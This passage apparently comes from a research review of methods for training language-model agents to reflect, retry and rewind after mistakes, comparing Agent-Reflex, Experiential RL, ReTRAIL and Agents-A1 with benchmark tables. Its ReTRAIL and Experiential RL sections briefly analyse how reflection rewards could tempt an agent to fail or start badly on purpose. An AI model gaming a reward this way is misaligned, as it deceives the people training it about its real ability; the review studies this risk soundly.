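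The evidence from outside the original tests is discouraging. When Dong and colleagues reproduced Agent-R with Qwen3-8B, it averaged 40.1 on their five tool-use benchmarks, while the model without Agent-R training averaged 40.2. Agent-R scored higher on two benchmarks and lower on the other three. This is a rival team's reproduction on tasks it chose, so it can't settle how good the original method is.

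Their own method, Agent-Reflex, makes recovery examples on a larger scale:

1. The researchers build 557 simulated services with 60 tasks each. They insert tool failures modelled on 24,510 real error messages.
2. Nine models of different sizes attempt the tasks. Another model compares successful and failed runs of the same task and writes recovery rules, 1,170 in all.
3. Qwen3-8B, the model in training, tries tasks again with a relevant rule in its context. It starts either from just before the first mistake or from the beginning of the task. In a third variant, a simulated user supplies the correction.
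4. A program keeps only the attempts that complete the task and deletes the rule from the saved text. The model then learns to imitate the recovery without the rule.
5. Reinforcement learning follows, with some runs in faulty environments and a reward for completing the task. The same model, shown the recovery rule, also rescores each action from these runs. Actions that the rule makes more likely receive more weight in training.

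Step 3 resets the environment to its state before the mistake, so some of these examples may teach the model to avoid errors more than to recover from them.

Agent-Reflex raised the average score over the five benchmarks from 40.2 to 58.6, and the score on AgentNoiseBench, which adds tool and user errors, from 12.3 to 29.1. Much of the gain in the average probably comes from practice with a wide range of tools, since the best rival, which trained on many simulated services without Agent-Reflex's reflection stage, averaged 53.6. On VitaBench, the benchmark with the longest tasks, Agent-Reflex scored 17.5, compared with 11.4 for the untrained model. Removing any one type of recovery example lowered the score on the noisy version of τ²-Bench from 45.9 by 2.9 to 4.6 points. Recovery training therefore seems to help, though by less than the full gain in the average.

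### Reflecting and retrying during training

*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds Reflexion's loop into training. The agent attempts a task, and if the reward is too low, it reads the feedback and writes a reflection. It then tries again with the reflection in its context. The first attempt and the retry each earn their own reward, and the reflection earns the same reward as the retry. Finally, the model learns to produce each successful retry directly from the task, without the reflection. A memory stores the reflections that worked for use in later training tasks.

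The reflection's reward depends only on how well the retry goes, so failing on purpose does not increase it. After training, the agent doesn't need to reflect.

The tests used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3 on HotPotQA and two grid puzzles, Frozen Lake and Sokoban. The researchers did not tell the agents the rules of the puzzles. Ordinary reinforcement learning used ten attempts per task, and the new method used five first attempts and five retries. The table shows the final average reward, where 1 is the maximum.

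| Model and task | Ordinary training | Retry with the raw record | Reflect and retry, no memory | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, Frozen Lake | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3, HotPotQA | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Olmo-3, Frozen Lake | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Olmo-3, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Olmo-3, HotPotQA | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

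The baseline is a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Reflection helped in every row, while the memory made little difference. The memory may have hurt Olmo-3 on Sokoban, and Shi and colleagues suggest that it spread inaccurate early reflections. Most of Qwen3's gain on Sokoban came from the retry itself, since a retry with only the raw record of the first attempt raised the reward from 0.06 to 0.59.

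The model learns to produce the corrected run from the start, so the method mainly teaches it to avoid mistakes it made in training. An agent still has to notice unfamiliar dead ends, and these tests do not measure whether it does.

### Rewinding the environment

ReTRAIL comes closest to training the decision to turn back. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Travel Back to Move Forward*, give the agent a rewind action that restores the environment to an earlier state. The agent chooses when to rewind and how far. It then writes a short reflection on the abandoned branch and continues from the restored state. The harness removes the branch from the context but keeps the reflection. In Sokoban, for example, an agent that has pushed a box into a corner can't pull it out, but it can rewind to before the push and record that the corner is a trap.

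Training uses two rewards. The agent's actions, including the decision to rewind, earn credit for the progress made by the end of the branch, and for doing better than other branches that started from the same state. The reflection earns

reward = progress after rewinding − progress on the abandoned branch

If the abandoned branch completed two subgoals and the new one completes five, the reflection receives a reward of 3. Because the reward measures improvement, a worse first branch would raise it. ReTRAIL limits the incentive to start badly by using this reward to train only the text of the reflection, while actions in a poor branch still receive less credit. The same weights produce both the reflection and the actions, so the reward could still influence the actions.

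The table gives the percentage of tasks that Qwen3-4B solved. Each trial had a limit of 60 model calls, and trials in the last column allowed up to three attempts after failures that would normally end the game.

| Benchmark | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with rewind | ReTRAIL without rewind | ReTRAIL with rewind | ReTRAIL, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineSweeper | 3.5 | 54.6 | 51.6 | 58.8 | 63.5 | 95.3 |
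| Sokoban | 6.0 | 70.3 | 68.9 | 76.6 | 87.5 | 93.7 |
| ALFWorld | 35.0 | 91.3 | 90.8 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 98.5 |
| ScienceWorld | 8.0 | 48.9 | 47.5 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 71.2 |

Most of the gain over the untrained model comes from reinforcement learning in general. Adding a rewind action slightly lowered the success of the GRPO agents, which had not trained with it, but raised ReTRAIL's on all four benchmarks. Agents therefore need practice with backtracking to benefit from it. The advantage of rewinding within one attempt grew with task length, from 1.3 points on short tasks to 7.8 on long ones.

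An agent that steps on a mine in MineSweeper and then rewinds knows where that mine is, so part of the gain behind the 95.3% success rate comes from information that the normal game would never allow it to use. The reflections still mattered, since success over three attempts fell to 69.7% when the agent kept the raw record of the abandoned branch instead of a reflection.

When Ye and colleagues rewarded reflections only for the progress made after rewinding, without subtracting the earlier progress, success over three attempts fell by 15.1 points on MineSweeper and 8.8 points on Sokoban. This reward is harder to exploit, but agents learned less from it in this test.

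### Transfer beyond games and small models

These experiments mostly train models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on puzzles, simulated households, shops and tool calls. Several test the agent on new instances of the same kind of task. There is some evidence of wider transfer. Agent-Reflex trained on simulated services and improved on separate benchmarks, and ReTRAIL kept its lead when researchers added more mines or boxes. Neither result shows that the skill carries over to a different kind of work.

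The methods also depend on conditions that research tasks often lack. ReTRAIL needs an environment that a program can restore exactly, and Ye and colleagues warn that rewinding a simulation does not undo actions in the real world. The garden's harness could restore files but not GPU hours. Milestones and branch comparisons need a dependable measure of progress, but the garden's validation scores are noisy. In a single comparison, a slightly better new approach can score worse than the abandoned one, and the reflection that led to it would then receive a negative reward.

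The compute required is another obstacle. Sixteen 24-hour runs take 384 GPU-hours and yield one comparison for one task. Training on short puzzles can include thousands of such comparisons.

### Machine-learning engineering and general coding training

Agents-A1 learned machine-learning engineering by imitating a teacher model. The developers of Agents-A1 collected the teacher's runs on Kaggle-style competitions, in a harness that stores candidate scripts as a tree. The agent can patch an existing script, write a new one that starts a separate branch, mark a suspicious score as invalid, and record failed strategies. The developers kept only runs that ended with a competitive submission, and removed stretches in which the work got worse.

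On MLE-bench Lite, the starting model won medals in 24.2% of runs, the model after imitation training in 39.4%, and the final model in 43.9%. With three runs on each of 22 competitions, that is 16, 26 and 29 medals out of 66, so the first gain is substantial but the second is only three medals. Part of the improvement may come from learning to use the harness's tools, and the results do not show whether the model left failing approaches sooner. Removing the stretches that got worse makes the training examples cleaner, but it may also remove the moments when the teacher noticed a failure and turned back.

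Brilliantov and colleagues suspect that general training on long coding tasks already teaches agents to backtrack and change strategy. If so, special training may be unnecessary. Agents often practice recovery in coding tasks, because a crash or a failing test shows that something is wrong.

The CRUX runs suggest that this practice has limits, because those agents did the engineering well but misjudged which research ideas to drop. General coding training may therefore teach an agent to recover from errors that the environment reports, but teach it much less about when to give up an idea that produces no error. A direct test would give a copy of a strong coding model extra training on changing approach, then compare it with the original on tasks where the first plausible approach is a poor one.
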